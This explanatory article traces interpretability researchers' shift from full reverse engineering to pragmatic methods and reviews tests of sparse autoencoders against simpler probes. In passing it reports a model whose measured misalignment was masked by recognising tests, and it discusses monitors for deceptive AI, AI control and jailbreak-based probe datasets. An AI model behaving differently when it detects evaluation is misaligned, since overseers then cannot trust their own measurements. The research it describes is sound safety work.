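# The shift from ambitious to pragmatic interpretability among its former proponents

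## Full reverse engineering as a goal, and who moved away from it

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. An automatic training procedure sets its billions of parameters, the numbers used in those operations, by adjusting them slightly over many examples until the outputs are good. Anyone with access can inspect every number in the finished network, but nobody, including its makers, can tell why it behaves as it does simply by reading them.

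Chris Olah, working at Google and later at OpenAI and Anthropic, hoped to reverse engineer neural networks completely or nearly so, much as an engineer recovers readable source code from a compiled program. This aim is now called ambitious interpretability. In 2025 several well-known researchers gave it up as a working goal. The most prominent were the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and its leader Neel Nanda, one of the field's founding figures. In December of that year they announced a turn to *pragmatic interpretability*, which uses interpretability methods, or any simpler ones that work, and measures success by results on safety-relevant tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had made a similar turn more than two years earlier, but it drew much less attention. Other researchers still aim for full or nearly full reverse engineering.

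### The working vocabulary

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a language model that answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. This example is enough to introduce most of the field's terms.

The model turns each word of the question into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes them. These intermediate values, called *activations*, hold what the model has computed so far. Unlike the parameters, they change from one question to the next.

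The network has computed, among other things, that the question concerns Texas, though the question never uses that word. A *feature* is a property like this, of the input or of the model's own processing, that the network represents internally, often as a direction. If we treat the activations at one point in the network as an arrow in a space of thousands of dimensions, the Texas feature is more strongly active the further the arrow extends along the Texas direction.

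Networks would be easier to interpret if each neuron (a single unit of the network) represented one feature. In early work on image networks, researchers found some such neurons, including a car detector that responded when wheel detectors fired below it. In language models, Amodei recalls, Anthropic's researchers found that the vast majority of neurons responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts. They explain this by *superposition*, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A neuron that helps to represent Texas might also help to represent legal jargon and the colour green.

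A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that researchers train to undo the overlap. It rewrites the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. If this works, the features in use on the Dallas question are recognisable, such as Dallas, Texas and capital city. The rebuilt activations never quite match the originals, and the difference is the approximation error. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more.

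A *circuit* is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Here the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin.

Simpler tools don't need the dictionary. To build a *linear probe* for Texas, a researcher collects activations from texts about Texas and from other texts, then fits a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations and classifies a text as being about Texas if the sum passes a threshold. To build a *steering vector*, she subtracts the average activations on the other texts from the average on the Texas texts. She then adds this vector to the model's activations while it runs, or subtracts it to suppress the concept. Anthropic did something similar with an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the feature was turned up, the model's responses included mentions of the bridge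 in unrelated conversations.

The ambitious camp long distrusted probes because a probe can detect a concept in a layer that has no feature for it. *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) describes an image network that has detectors for dog snouts, dog fur and eyes in one layer, but a detector for whole dog heads only in a later one. A probe on the earlier layer will identify dog heads very well, since snout, fur and eyes together predict them, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network already has a dog-head feature there. Olah therefore recommended working upward from small parts that researchers can verify.

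A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin." Reading it requires no access to the model's internals, but it can also mislead. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda gave the example of models asked to compare the atomic numbers of magnesium and aluminium. They sometimes gave inconsistent answers when the questioner swapped the order of the two elements, and their written reasoning never mentioned the order.

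### What the proponents hoped for

The earliest broad statement of the goal is second-hand. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger summarized his understanding of Olah's views after much discussion with him, and warned that the interpretation was his own. In his account, the main use of interpretability is to audit models before deployment. Developers look inside a finished model to see what it has learned, and if they find something dangerous, they discard the model and try again. Olah's team at OpenAI measured its progress with an auditing game. One researcher altered an image classifier so that, for example, it labeled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. A colleague then had to identify the change from the model's internals, without looking at its mistakes.

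The audit relied on Olah's expectation that people could turn a network into code they can read, a sort of compilation in reverse. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, but it would be faithful to the network. He based this partly on his observation that the stronger image network InceptionV1 was easier to interpret than the older AlexNet, perhaps because weaker networks lack the capacity for clean concepts. He guessed that stronger networks would keep getting easier to interpret up to about human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay crisp but become alien to us. Hubinger made the audit conditional on the model not actively trying to deceive the tools.

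Four years later, writing for himself, Olah described a more ambitious goal. For safety, he wrote, researchers want to make claims such as "a model will never lie". Machine learning normally works with averages over a set of examples, but a claim with "never" in it covers every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the tests, and nobody can try them all. Olah thought researchers could instead go through a complete set of features one by one. The obstacles were superposition, which hides the features, and scale. He called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said there was a significant chance that the whole direction would fail. Those caveats are relevant when critics describe the later retreat as a broken promise.

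Amodei's essay uses a medical analogy instead of the programmer's one. He wanted the equivalent of a highly accurate MRI for AI models, which would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie or seek power to weaknesses that let users get round the safeguards. Developers would scan a model, treat the problems they found and scan it again. He wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within five to ten years, and he set Anthropic the nearer goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

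These goals differ, and achieving one does not automatically achieve the others. In Hubinger's post, Olah wants to explain every computation. Amodei wants something close to being able to ask any question about a model and get an answer. In 2023, Olah wanted a guarantee.

Researchers can measure, roughly, how near they are to explaining every computation. They take out one component, put a human-made explanation in its place, and see how much of the network's performance comes back:

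share explained = (L_removed − L_explanation) / (L_removed − L_original)

L is the network's average error in predicting text. L_original is the error of the unmodified network, L_removed is the error when the component outputs only its average value, and L_explanation is the error when the explanation replaces the component. A perfect explanation scores 1.

In a 2023 written debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, Nanda and sceptics from Redwood argued about how much performance an explanation must recover to be good enough. Nanda's best example was a component of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, that makes the model less likely to repeat earlier words. A loose version of the explanation recovered 77 per cent of the performance, and a more specific one recovered 30 to 40 per cent. The sceptics wanted about 99 per cent. On their rough arithmetic, GPT-2 Small gets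 most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale, so an explanation of GPT-4 that recovers less than 98 per cent may cover only what the weaker GPT-3.5 could also do. The abilities that make GPT-4 worth worrying about could all lie in the remainder. Nanda found this compelling, but replied that the difference that matters for safety probably comes much more from a few crucial places where GPT-4 gets things right than from a slight improvement everywhere. If so, a good explanation of those places might be enough. The score cannot settle this, because it gives all prediction error the same weight.

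Even a perfect score would not by itself answer questions. Someone with the complete source code of an operating system still can't say offhand whether it ever leaks a password. Olah knew this, and compared circuits to assembly language, the low-level instructions that programmers can use to check a claim but seldom work in. He hoped that features would fall into families, so that people could find their way among millions of them. A good instrument might also answer most of the questions that come up while most of the network stays unexplained.

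A guarantee is even harder, because the one per cent that a doctor could leave unexplained may be enough to hide a lie. It also requires defining a "deliberate" failure in terms of the internals, and Olah admitted that it was very unclear how to do this. Nanda seems to have doubted the guarantee for about two years by the time his team publicly changed course. In the 2023 debate, the speaker defending the field was already pessimistic about listing every feature in order to rule out a deceptive one, which he thought would take coverage of about 99.9 per cent. The circulating copy does not label the speakers, but this one is apparently Nanda, since he talks about his own students' work.

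### Who changed course, and when

"Giving up on" ambitious interpretability can mean several things. One researcher may stop believing that full reverse engineering is feasible. Another may still think it is feasible but no longer believe that safety depends on it. Another may keep both beliefs but work on something else that seems more urgent. Another may only change what she calls her work.

Redwood Research moved away from full reverse engineering early. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt trace the decisive doubts to December 2022, when Redwood was running a training camp in mechanistic interpretability. During a week's break, Shlegeris asked himself whether the approach made sense and grew steadily more sceptical. He and Greenblatt had tried and failed to explain fairly simple things, such as when a model writes "is"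 rather than "was". They also felt that the literature had led them to expect a higher level of understanding than anyone had.

Then they went through the possible uses, asking which safety problems require understanding a model's internals, or at least working with them. Very often they found an easier approach that didn't need human-readable explanations. In the first half of 2023 they still worked with model internals, but they became stricter about comparing every method with the best simple alternative (the *baseline*). In one project, on detecting backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour) while a model runs, they began with elaborate methods and discovered rather late that simple ones worked better. By the end of that year their main agenda was AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers. The two of them are recalling this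 three years later and are not always sure of the order of events, but the overall direction is clear enough.

Greenblatt doubts that full reverse engineering is feasible, and not only because progress has been slow. Biologists can describe a cell in terms of proteins because proteins are natural units, but a neural network may have no such units above the mathematics of its architecture, in which case any simpler description loses something. He does not call the work hopeless, and Shlegeris now thinks interpretability research may be worth doing for reasons other than the original one. Both are irritated that the field, as they see it, changed its goals without saying so. As evidence, Greenblatt cites Hubinger's 2019 post and asks whether everyone has given up on decoding whole models into understandable code.

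Individual researchers were leaving as well. About a year before Google DeepMind's announcement, Daniel Tan explained his departure in *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*. He had made little progress in six months of mechanistic work. He had become pessimistic about the field, but he attributed his lack of progress mainly to motivation, because he did not enjoy working on fundamental methods. His case is therefore weak evidence about the goal, and he hardly presented it as stronger.

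*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, January 2025) reviewed the field and set out an agenda for it. Its co-authors included Nanda, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic and David Bau of Northeastern University, who would soon take different positions from one another.

Nanda's team then moved in steps:

- **March 2025.** The team announced that it was giving sparse autoencoders a lower priority, according to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). It had compared them with simpler methods and been disappointed. This concerned one technique, and the team did not call it useless. In the same month Nanda and Clymer (2025), in *White-box Methods for AI Control*, a public conversation, discussed a wider shift from perfect understanding to practical problem-solving.
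- **May 2025.** Nanda argued in a post that interpretability would not reliably find deceptive AI. He later told Wiblin which misconception he had been trying to combat: that nobody can trust a network until someone interprets it, and that everybody can be confident in it afterwards. No field of safety can offer such confidence, in his view. A way to find deceptive models with middling reliability would still be a great help.
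- **September 2025.** The podcast released the July interview. Wiblin's introduction sums up Nanda's position as a warning that the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead", since nobody will reach deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level systems. Nanda had gone from seeing a low chance of an enormous benefit to seeing a high chance of a medium-sized one.
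- **December 2025.** The team made the change official, with reasons, in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

The December statement is more careful about feasibility than Wiblin's phrase suggests. The team wrote that near-complete reverse engineering still feels "far out of reach", but they could not rule out that it would work with time and investment, and they did not want everyone to stop. They were much firmer that interpretability tools can do good without complete understanding, and they thought the next researcher to enter the field would probably achieve more on tasks tied to safety. They also addressed the objection that this was just giving up, and agreed that it was in a strictly technical sense.

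The team also changed how it allocated its effort. It used the term "North Star" for the real intermediate goal that a project serves. That goal had been reverse engineering, but would now be a concrete step towards the safe arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. Team members disagreed about how much room to leave for research driven by curiosity alone.

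The team said its new work was not mechanistic interpretability, but that it did not much care what anyone called the team. It had previously limited itself to work that both used a model's internals and aimed at understanding. It now accepted work that did either, including reading a chain of thought and steering a model that nobody understands. It had also dropped the belief, once supported by Olah's dog-head example, that methods that look inside a model are inherently more rigorous than methods that do not.

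Nanda was blunter in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, than his team had been in writing. He said, with an expletive, that pursuing near-complete understanding had been basically useless on the problem he chose as his main example. Using the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts had worked.

Jack Lindsey's team of five at Anthropic produced that showpiece. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown a misalignment rate of zero on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. The researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. According to the Google DeepMind team, whose account Lindsey helped with, his group usually starts from an interesting question or an odd behaviour and tries every available tool until it understands what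 is happening. The group likes to use an objective task as a final check but is wary of letting one guide the research. Lindsey's projects are pragmatic, but they don't amount to a renunciation of full reverse engineering. He works at a company whose chief executive had called that same spring for a scan that would fully reveal a model's workings.

| Who | When | Is it feasible? | Is it necessary? | Effort | Label |
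|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | December 2022 to late 2023 | Much less likely than they had thought | No, easier routes usually exist | Moved to AI control | Changed with the work |
| Daniel Tan | About the start of 2025 | More pessimistic | No clear statement | Moved | From "mechanistic" to "prosaic" |
| Nanda's team, Google DeepMind | March to December 2025 | Far out of reach, not ruled out | No | Moved | Indifferent |
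| Lindsey's team, Anthropic | Visible by late 2025 | No known change | Does its work without it | On pragmatic projects | No known change |

The column on necessity probably matters most for Nanda's team. Its members want to judge ambitious work as they judge everything else, by what it achieves on tasks, and no longer by how small its approximation error is. A technical breakthrough would therefore have to prove useful on tasks before it brought them back to reverse engineering, whereas the breakthrough alone might be enough if they had only doubted that reverse engineering could succeed in time.

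### Who kept the old goal

Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, posted on 5 December 2025. Bau also replied, with *In Defense of Curiosity*. Curiosity is a broader cause than complete reverse engineering, because one can want open-ended science of neural networks without ever expecting to finish it.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Amodei does not appear to have withdrawn the 2027 target, which has not yet come due. Shlegeris and Greenblatt fear that the company's leadership is counting on interpretability to solve far more of the safety problem than it can. They also say that some Anthropic staff share their annoyance but keep quiet about it. Shlegeris and Greenblatt are outsiders reporting private conversations, so this is at best a hint that opinion inside the company is more divided than its public statements suggest.

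As of early October 2026, nobody in the table seems to have returned to full reverse engineering as a goal. Nanda's team has given sparse autoencoders a lower priority but has not abandoned them. Three weeks after announcing its new direction, it released Gemma Scope 2, a new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for Google's open models. Its work in 2026 has otherwise followed that direction. For instance, it has built very simple AI agents that find differences in behaviour between two models, and has traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from example answers.

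## Sparse autoencoders tested against simpler methods

Google DeepMind's interpretability team began to change course in March 2025 with a negative assessment of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which it and much of the field had put a great deal of work into. Ambitious interpretability needed something like an SAE because researchers can't check every feature of a network without first separating the features that overlap. Doubts about SAEs arose when researchers asked whether they outperformed older, simpler methods on tasks that both could do.

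### What SAE training optimises

An SAE has two halves. The encoder takes one set of activations x, a list of a few thousand numbers, and turns it into a much longer list z with one entry for each feature in the dictionary. Most of these entries are zero. The decoder holds a direction for each feature. It multiplies each direction by the feature's entry in z and adds up the results, which gives x̂, the rebuilt activations. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the standard design, in which training adjusts both halves to make a single quantity as small as possible:

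loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The reconstruction error, ‖x − x̂‖², is the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The sparsity penalty, λ‖z‖₁, is the sum of the entries of z multiplied by λ, which the researcher chooses. If λ were zero, the SAE could rebuild x from thousands of slightly active features, and nobody could interpret the result. Raising λ increases the penalty on active features, so the SAE uses fewer of them and rebuilds x less accurately.

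The penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be strongly active, so Gao's team, then at OpenAI, dropped it. They kept the k largest entries of z and set the rest to zero. Most of the experiments below used Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs that Google DeepMind released in 2024. These SAEs give each feature a threshold and penalise the number of features that exceed their thresholds.

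An SAE learns its dictionary from raw activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each entry means, usually by having a language model describe the texts on which the feature is active. SAEs were attractive because researchers didn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with a linear probe. With a complete dictionary in which every entry meant one thing, a researcher could fully describe any activations with a short list of features, such as Dallas, Texas and capital city. Such a dictionary would also have provided the list Olah needed for his plan to go through all of a model's features.

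But the formula doesn't measure whether the features mean anything. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary could rebuild every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time, by giving each activation its own entry, but it would explain nothing. Real dictionaries also have dead entries, which no longer activate. In an Anthropic SAE with 34 million features, apparently the one behind Amodei's figure of more than 30 million, only 12 million still activated.

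### Why 98 per cent was less than it sounded

Researchers could not judge an SAE by its training loss, so they looked for a measure tied to the model's behaviour. The usual one was *loss recovered*, the same fraction that Nanda and the Redwood sceptics had argued over, but applied to an SAE instead of a human explanation. To calculate it, researchers feed the later layers x̂ instead of x and measure what fraction of the performance lost by removing the layer is restored. Removing the layer usually means setting all its activations to zero.

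In a hypothetical example, a model's loss, meaning its average error in predicting text, is 2.0 when the model is intact, 10.0 with a layer removed, and 2.2 with the SAE spliced in. Loss recovered is then (10.0 − 2.2) / (10.0 − 2.0), or 97.5 per cent. If loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05), where compute is the computing power used in training, a model trained on a fraction f of the original compute has a loss f^(−0.05) times as high. The SAE raised the loss by a factor of 1.1, which matches f = 1.1^(−20), or about 0.15. So despite the score of 97.5 per cent, the spliced model predicts text only about as well as a model trained on 15 per cent of the compute.

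The 97.5 per cent score is high mostly because replacing the layer's activations with zeros raises the loss to 10.0. The zeros give later layers an input unlike anything from training, so the model predicts very badly and almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If zeroing had raised the loss only to 4.0, the same SAE would have recovered 90 per cent.

The figures measured in 2024 are similar to the invented ones. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and it recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss. With the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent as much compute. By this measure, the Redwood sceptics were close to right when they argued from rough arithmetic that the unrecovered 2 per cent might hold most of what mattered about GPT-4.

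The readability of features was also hard to score. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier automatic test gave a high score to an explanation that fitted every use of "stop", because it put too much weight on covering the feature's real activations and too little on avoiding false positives. They expected the problem to get worse as dictionaries grew and features became more specific.

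### Harmful intent and unfamiliar jailbreaks

In response, the Google DeepMind team stopped judging SAEs by measures specific to SAEs. In the team's March 2025 post, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues argued that if SAEs were eventually going to help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something possible. They chose the task of detecting harmful user requests from a model's activations, which can be described without mentioning interpretability.

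The team used Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Their training data had about 4,000 examples, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. They added jailbreaks, text meant to stop a model from refusing, to some of the harmful requests. They also made harmless prompts that look harmful, such as questions about how many words a dangerous request contains. They labeled a harmful request as harmful even if the jailbreak worked.

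The main test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with two jailbreaks not seen in training and new harmless disguises, such as asking for synonyms of the key words. The team expected SAEs to have an advantage here. An ordinary linear probe is dense, meaning it can put weight on all of the thousands of numbers in the activations, including those that reflect accidental quirks of the training prompts. A probe limited to a few SAE features should rely on the relevant ones, such as danger or violence, and these should still be present when the jailbreak changes.

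Instead, the dense probe generalized better than the SAE probes. The team scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on the best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. With about 20 features, the SAE probe fitted the training data and did well on new prompts of the same kinds, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap.

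The team also trained dense probes on x̂, the SAE's reconstruction, instead of on x. These probes scored about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. So the reconstruction had lost information about harmful intent, especially the kind that carries over to new situations, which can happen even when the average reconstruction error is small.

Smith and colleagues were unsure why, but suggested three possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts inside the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not isolate it. Alternatively, the concepts may be there, but the SAE learned them badly or missed some. The SAE may also represent accidental patterns as neatly as real ones, so restricting a probe to a few features would not favor the real ones. They suspected a mixture of these, and said they were now less sure that an ideal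 SAE should have outperformed the simpler methods.

They found the result disheartening, but it would not have been enough on its own to change their direction. They changed direction because it was consistent with other people's work on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge, and because the few clear successes seemed to come from rather contrived settings. They wrote that good uses should not be so hard to find if SAEs were the great advance people had hoped for. They guessed that the field had over-invested in SAEs, and put their own SAE research aside for the time being.

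### The same question on 113 datasets

The result from a single task may not be representative. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, such as whether a headline made the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Rajamanoharan and Nanda also co-authored this paper, so it is a broader test by some of the same people more than an independent check.

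The comparison simulates a practitioner who wants the best classifier for each task. She tries five standard methods, including a linear probe, nearest neighbours and a small neural network, keeps whichever does best on a validation set, and scores it on unseen test data. She then repeats this with SAE probes added to the options. If SAE probes are useful, her average test score should rise. With plenty of clean data, she picks an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and her average score falls slightly.

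In theory, SAEs were more likely to help when data were poor. The researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, reduced one answer to as little as 5 per cent of the examples, and flipped up to half of the training labels at random. On average, SAE probes did not help in any of these conditions. The researchers also changed the test questions in eight tasks, by translating them or by replacing historical figures with cartoon characters, and ordinary linear probes did better there too.

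In one of the failures, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the SAE had a feature labelled "mentions of living rooms". The feature scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 when the researchers translated them into French, because it did not activate on the French phrase. The label was accurate for English but suggested a more general concept than the SAE had learned, so someone relying on it to monitor a model would not have known that the feature missed the phrase in French.

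Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues tried to find out why they could not reproduce it. Their SAE probes read only the last token of each prompt and beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks. When they let the SAE probes use each feature's strongest activation anywhere in the prompt, as Anthropic had, the figure rose to 19.6 per cent. It fell to 8.7 per cent when they let the ordinary probes read the whole prompt too, which showed that much of the apparent advantage had come from weak baselines.

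Across eight SAE designs published between late 2023 and the end of 2024, newer designs did slightly better at probing, but the trend was too small to distinguish from chance. Better SAEs might still change the result. Kantamneni and colleagues, who presented the work at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, called it one carefully tested data point rather than a case against SAEs in general. They also acknowledged that probing is only a proxy for usefulness.

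### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

Researchers also want to steer models, that is, to change what they do, and SAEs had become well known when Anthropic used one to make Claude fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detecting concepts and steering with them on two small Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope features, 500 for each of the four layers studied, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each concept.

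In the steering test, each method was meant to bring the concept into the model's answers to ordinary requests. A second language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for presence of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
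|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not applicable | 0.615 |

The difference of averages is the method used to compute the Texas steering vector in the previous section. In prompting, a language model either judges whether the concept is present or writes an instruction for the Gemma model to include it.

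Wu and colleagues partly attribute the SAE's poor detection score to its feature labels. These came from an automatic process that tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas, so a feature may be good at detecting something other than what its label says. When the researchers used the examples to choose a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Counting words did almost as well, which suggests that many of these concepts were easy to detect.

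The steering column shows that other methods besides SAEs also did poorly. The linear probe, nearly the best detector, steered worse than the SAE. Among the methods that work on activations, only one that the researchers had designed themselves, at 0.543, came anywhere near further training, and prompting beat them all. Prompting is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a poem to mention baseball. But AxBench has little bearing on cases where safety researchers want a change they cannot get by asking the model, as when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests.

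### Two readings of a strong baseline

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, argued in an exchange with the Google DeepMind team that the probing experiments tested whether classifiers do better when they depend on a small number of sensible concepts. He had never thought the case for that idea strong. Even if an SAE broke activations down perfectly, he said, probes limited to a few of its features might generalise no better than dense probes.

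More generally, he saw two ways to interpret a simple method catching up with an SAE. The task may have been easier than people thought, which makes the SAE's earlier success on it weaker evidence for SAEs. Or interpretability may be needed less often than people thought, because it beats the alternatives on fewer tasks.

What a simpler method's success implies about the need for interpretability depends on the method. In an exercise at Anthropic, teams had to discover a hidden goal that colleagues had trained into a model, and searching the training data by meaning worked well. Marks took this almost entirely as evidence that people need interpretability less than he had thought, since the search doesn't use the model's internals. When a linear probe reveals a flaw in a dataset, however, credit only shifts from one interpretability method to another. But Marks would not count a probe as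 interpretability if it serves only as a classifier and nobody examines the direction it has found.

On that view, the harmful-intent result should have worried Google DeepMind about interpretability in general more than about SAEs. One team member replied that it should worry them about SAEs too. If SAEs are to be justified by their usefulness, he argued, harmful intent is the sort of thing they should help with. He would have accepted a slightly lower score, but a large gap suggested to him that the SAE did not have the right concept. His argument seems fair about usefulness, and the loss of information in the reconstructions supports it. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs find the model's own concepts.

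A commenter on the post argued that the model's concept of harmful intent may differ slightly from that of the people who built the dataset. An SAE that found the model's concept would do worse than a probe fitted to the dataset's version, yet it might better predict what the model will do. The commenter suggested testing whether SAE features predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it is about to refuse. By design, the March experiment did not test this, since its labels did not depend on whether the model complied.

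### Where SAEs did help

The SAE was still useful in the harmful-intent experiment. Early on, Smith and colleagues checked which SAE features best separated their harmful prompts from the harmless ones. A feature for question marks ranked near the top, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks, so they rewrote the data to remove this and similar differences. They doubted that they would have noticed the problem if they had used only linear probes and not read through the data by hand. The dense probe's winning score of 0.999 therefore came from data that the SAE had helped to correct.

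Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets. In a dataset of human and AI-written texts, the SAE feature that best told them apart responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one SAE feature repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and in many of those cases the labels were wrong. Three language models voted on a sample of the labels and marked a quarter of them as wrong.

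In both cases the researchers later made the same discovery with an ordinary probe, by running it over a large body of text or looking at where it disagreed with the labels, but they had already made it with the SAE and knew what to look for. The single SAE feature also did considerably better than the ordinary probe on the grammar sentences with wrong labels. The probe had learned from those labels, while an SAE learns without labels and so cannot pick up their mistakes.

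SAEs seem to be good at suggesting things that nobody had thought to check. A probe gives one direction for the concept the researcher chose, whereas an SAE breaks down the difference between two sets of texts into several features, each with at least a rough description. One of the Google DeepMind researchers, answering Marks, compared SAEs to clustering, which sorts data into groups that nobody defined in advance. Clustering is often helpful, and nobody expects it to find the one true set of categories. But he wasn't sure that SAEs are better at suggesting ideas than methods that need neither access to a model's internals nor expensive training beforehand.

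Marks was happy with the comparison because he had never thought interpretability had to be complete to be useful. He accepted that people who had hoped to list and check every feature had a good deal to reconsider. But he attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's value to unexpected discoveries. He expected more from cases where researchers know what is wrong but have no data that isolates it. His example was a classifier that guesses people's professions from their biographies and relies partly on gender. He and his colleagues had found the SAE features for gender and switched them off, without labelled examples that separated gender from profession.

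Here too a simple method was competitive, because deleting gendered words from the biographies worked well. Marks took this as a sign that the example was easy, but still thought the approach would be valuable on harder ones, such as separating the mechanism that makes a model give the answer it thinks is correct from the one that makes it give the answer its users think is correct. Another participant doubted that such cases would arise much in practice if researchers put as much effort into collecting the missing data as into interpretability.

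### The evidence from 2026

A later study has weakened the AxBench result. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, thought that bad labels had held SAEs back, so they replaced the labels with tags that people had put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature that was active in many posts tagged "baseball" and few others was labeled "baseball". They then steered a Gemma 2 model with up to 50 of the best-matching features. For several of the sites, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench.

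Prompting still outperformed SAEs, despite the claim in the paper's title that SAEs outperform simple baselines. Features brought a concept such as baseball into the answer almost as well as prompting did, so most of the remaining gap must lie in fluency and relevance. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features "controlled damage" to the model and think it less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right. They also chose the steering strength separately for each feature, and say that AxBench used one strength for all. But Wu and colleagues, who created AxBench, describe choosing it for each concept, so this probably explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen's choice of features explains more, since those features steered better than random ones even under the old labels.

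This improves the case for SAEs but partly undermines the original idea behind them. The best 50 matches are not a random sample of concepts, and finding them took a large collection of human labels, which SAEs were meant to make unnecessary.

Wang, Hu and colleagues found another way to choose features in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* (International Conference on Learning Representations, 2026). They amplified one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its next word. Features that caused large changes steered much better. On Gemma 2 9B, choosing these features raised the average AxBench-style score from 0.142 to 0.289. They tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the best, which may slightly overstate the gain, but the gains were similar or larger on two other models.

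They mainly asked whether readable features are also useful. They trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three models. To score readability, a language model described each feature from examples and then used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They compared this score with steering performance using Kendall's τ, calculated over all pairs of SAEs. It is 1 if the more readable SAE in every pair also steers better, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the more readable one always steers worse.

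Wang and colleagues found a Kendall's τ of 0.298 between how readable an SAE is and how well it works for steering. Ignoring ties, this means that the more readable SAE was better for steering in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They thought that the many features with no effect on the output might be hiding a stronger relation, but when they kept only the features that steer best, τ fell to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero.

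A developer who wants to steer a model therefore learns very little from an SAE's readability score. The finding does not extend to looking for surprises in a dataset, the use for which SAEs have the best record, because people doing this need readable features and may not care whether those features can steer a model.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions in which one half keeps its random starting values and only the rest is trained. In probing with the five best features, the partly trained SAEs scored within 3 to 8 per cent of the fully trained ones. In a dictionary of many thousands of features, a few seem to correlate with almost any concept, whether or not the SAE has found the features that the network uses. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that it has found them, and earlier claims for SAEs based on such scores need a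 comparison with random dictionaries before anyone relies on them.

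## The argument for the change, premise by premise

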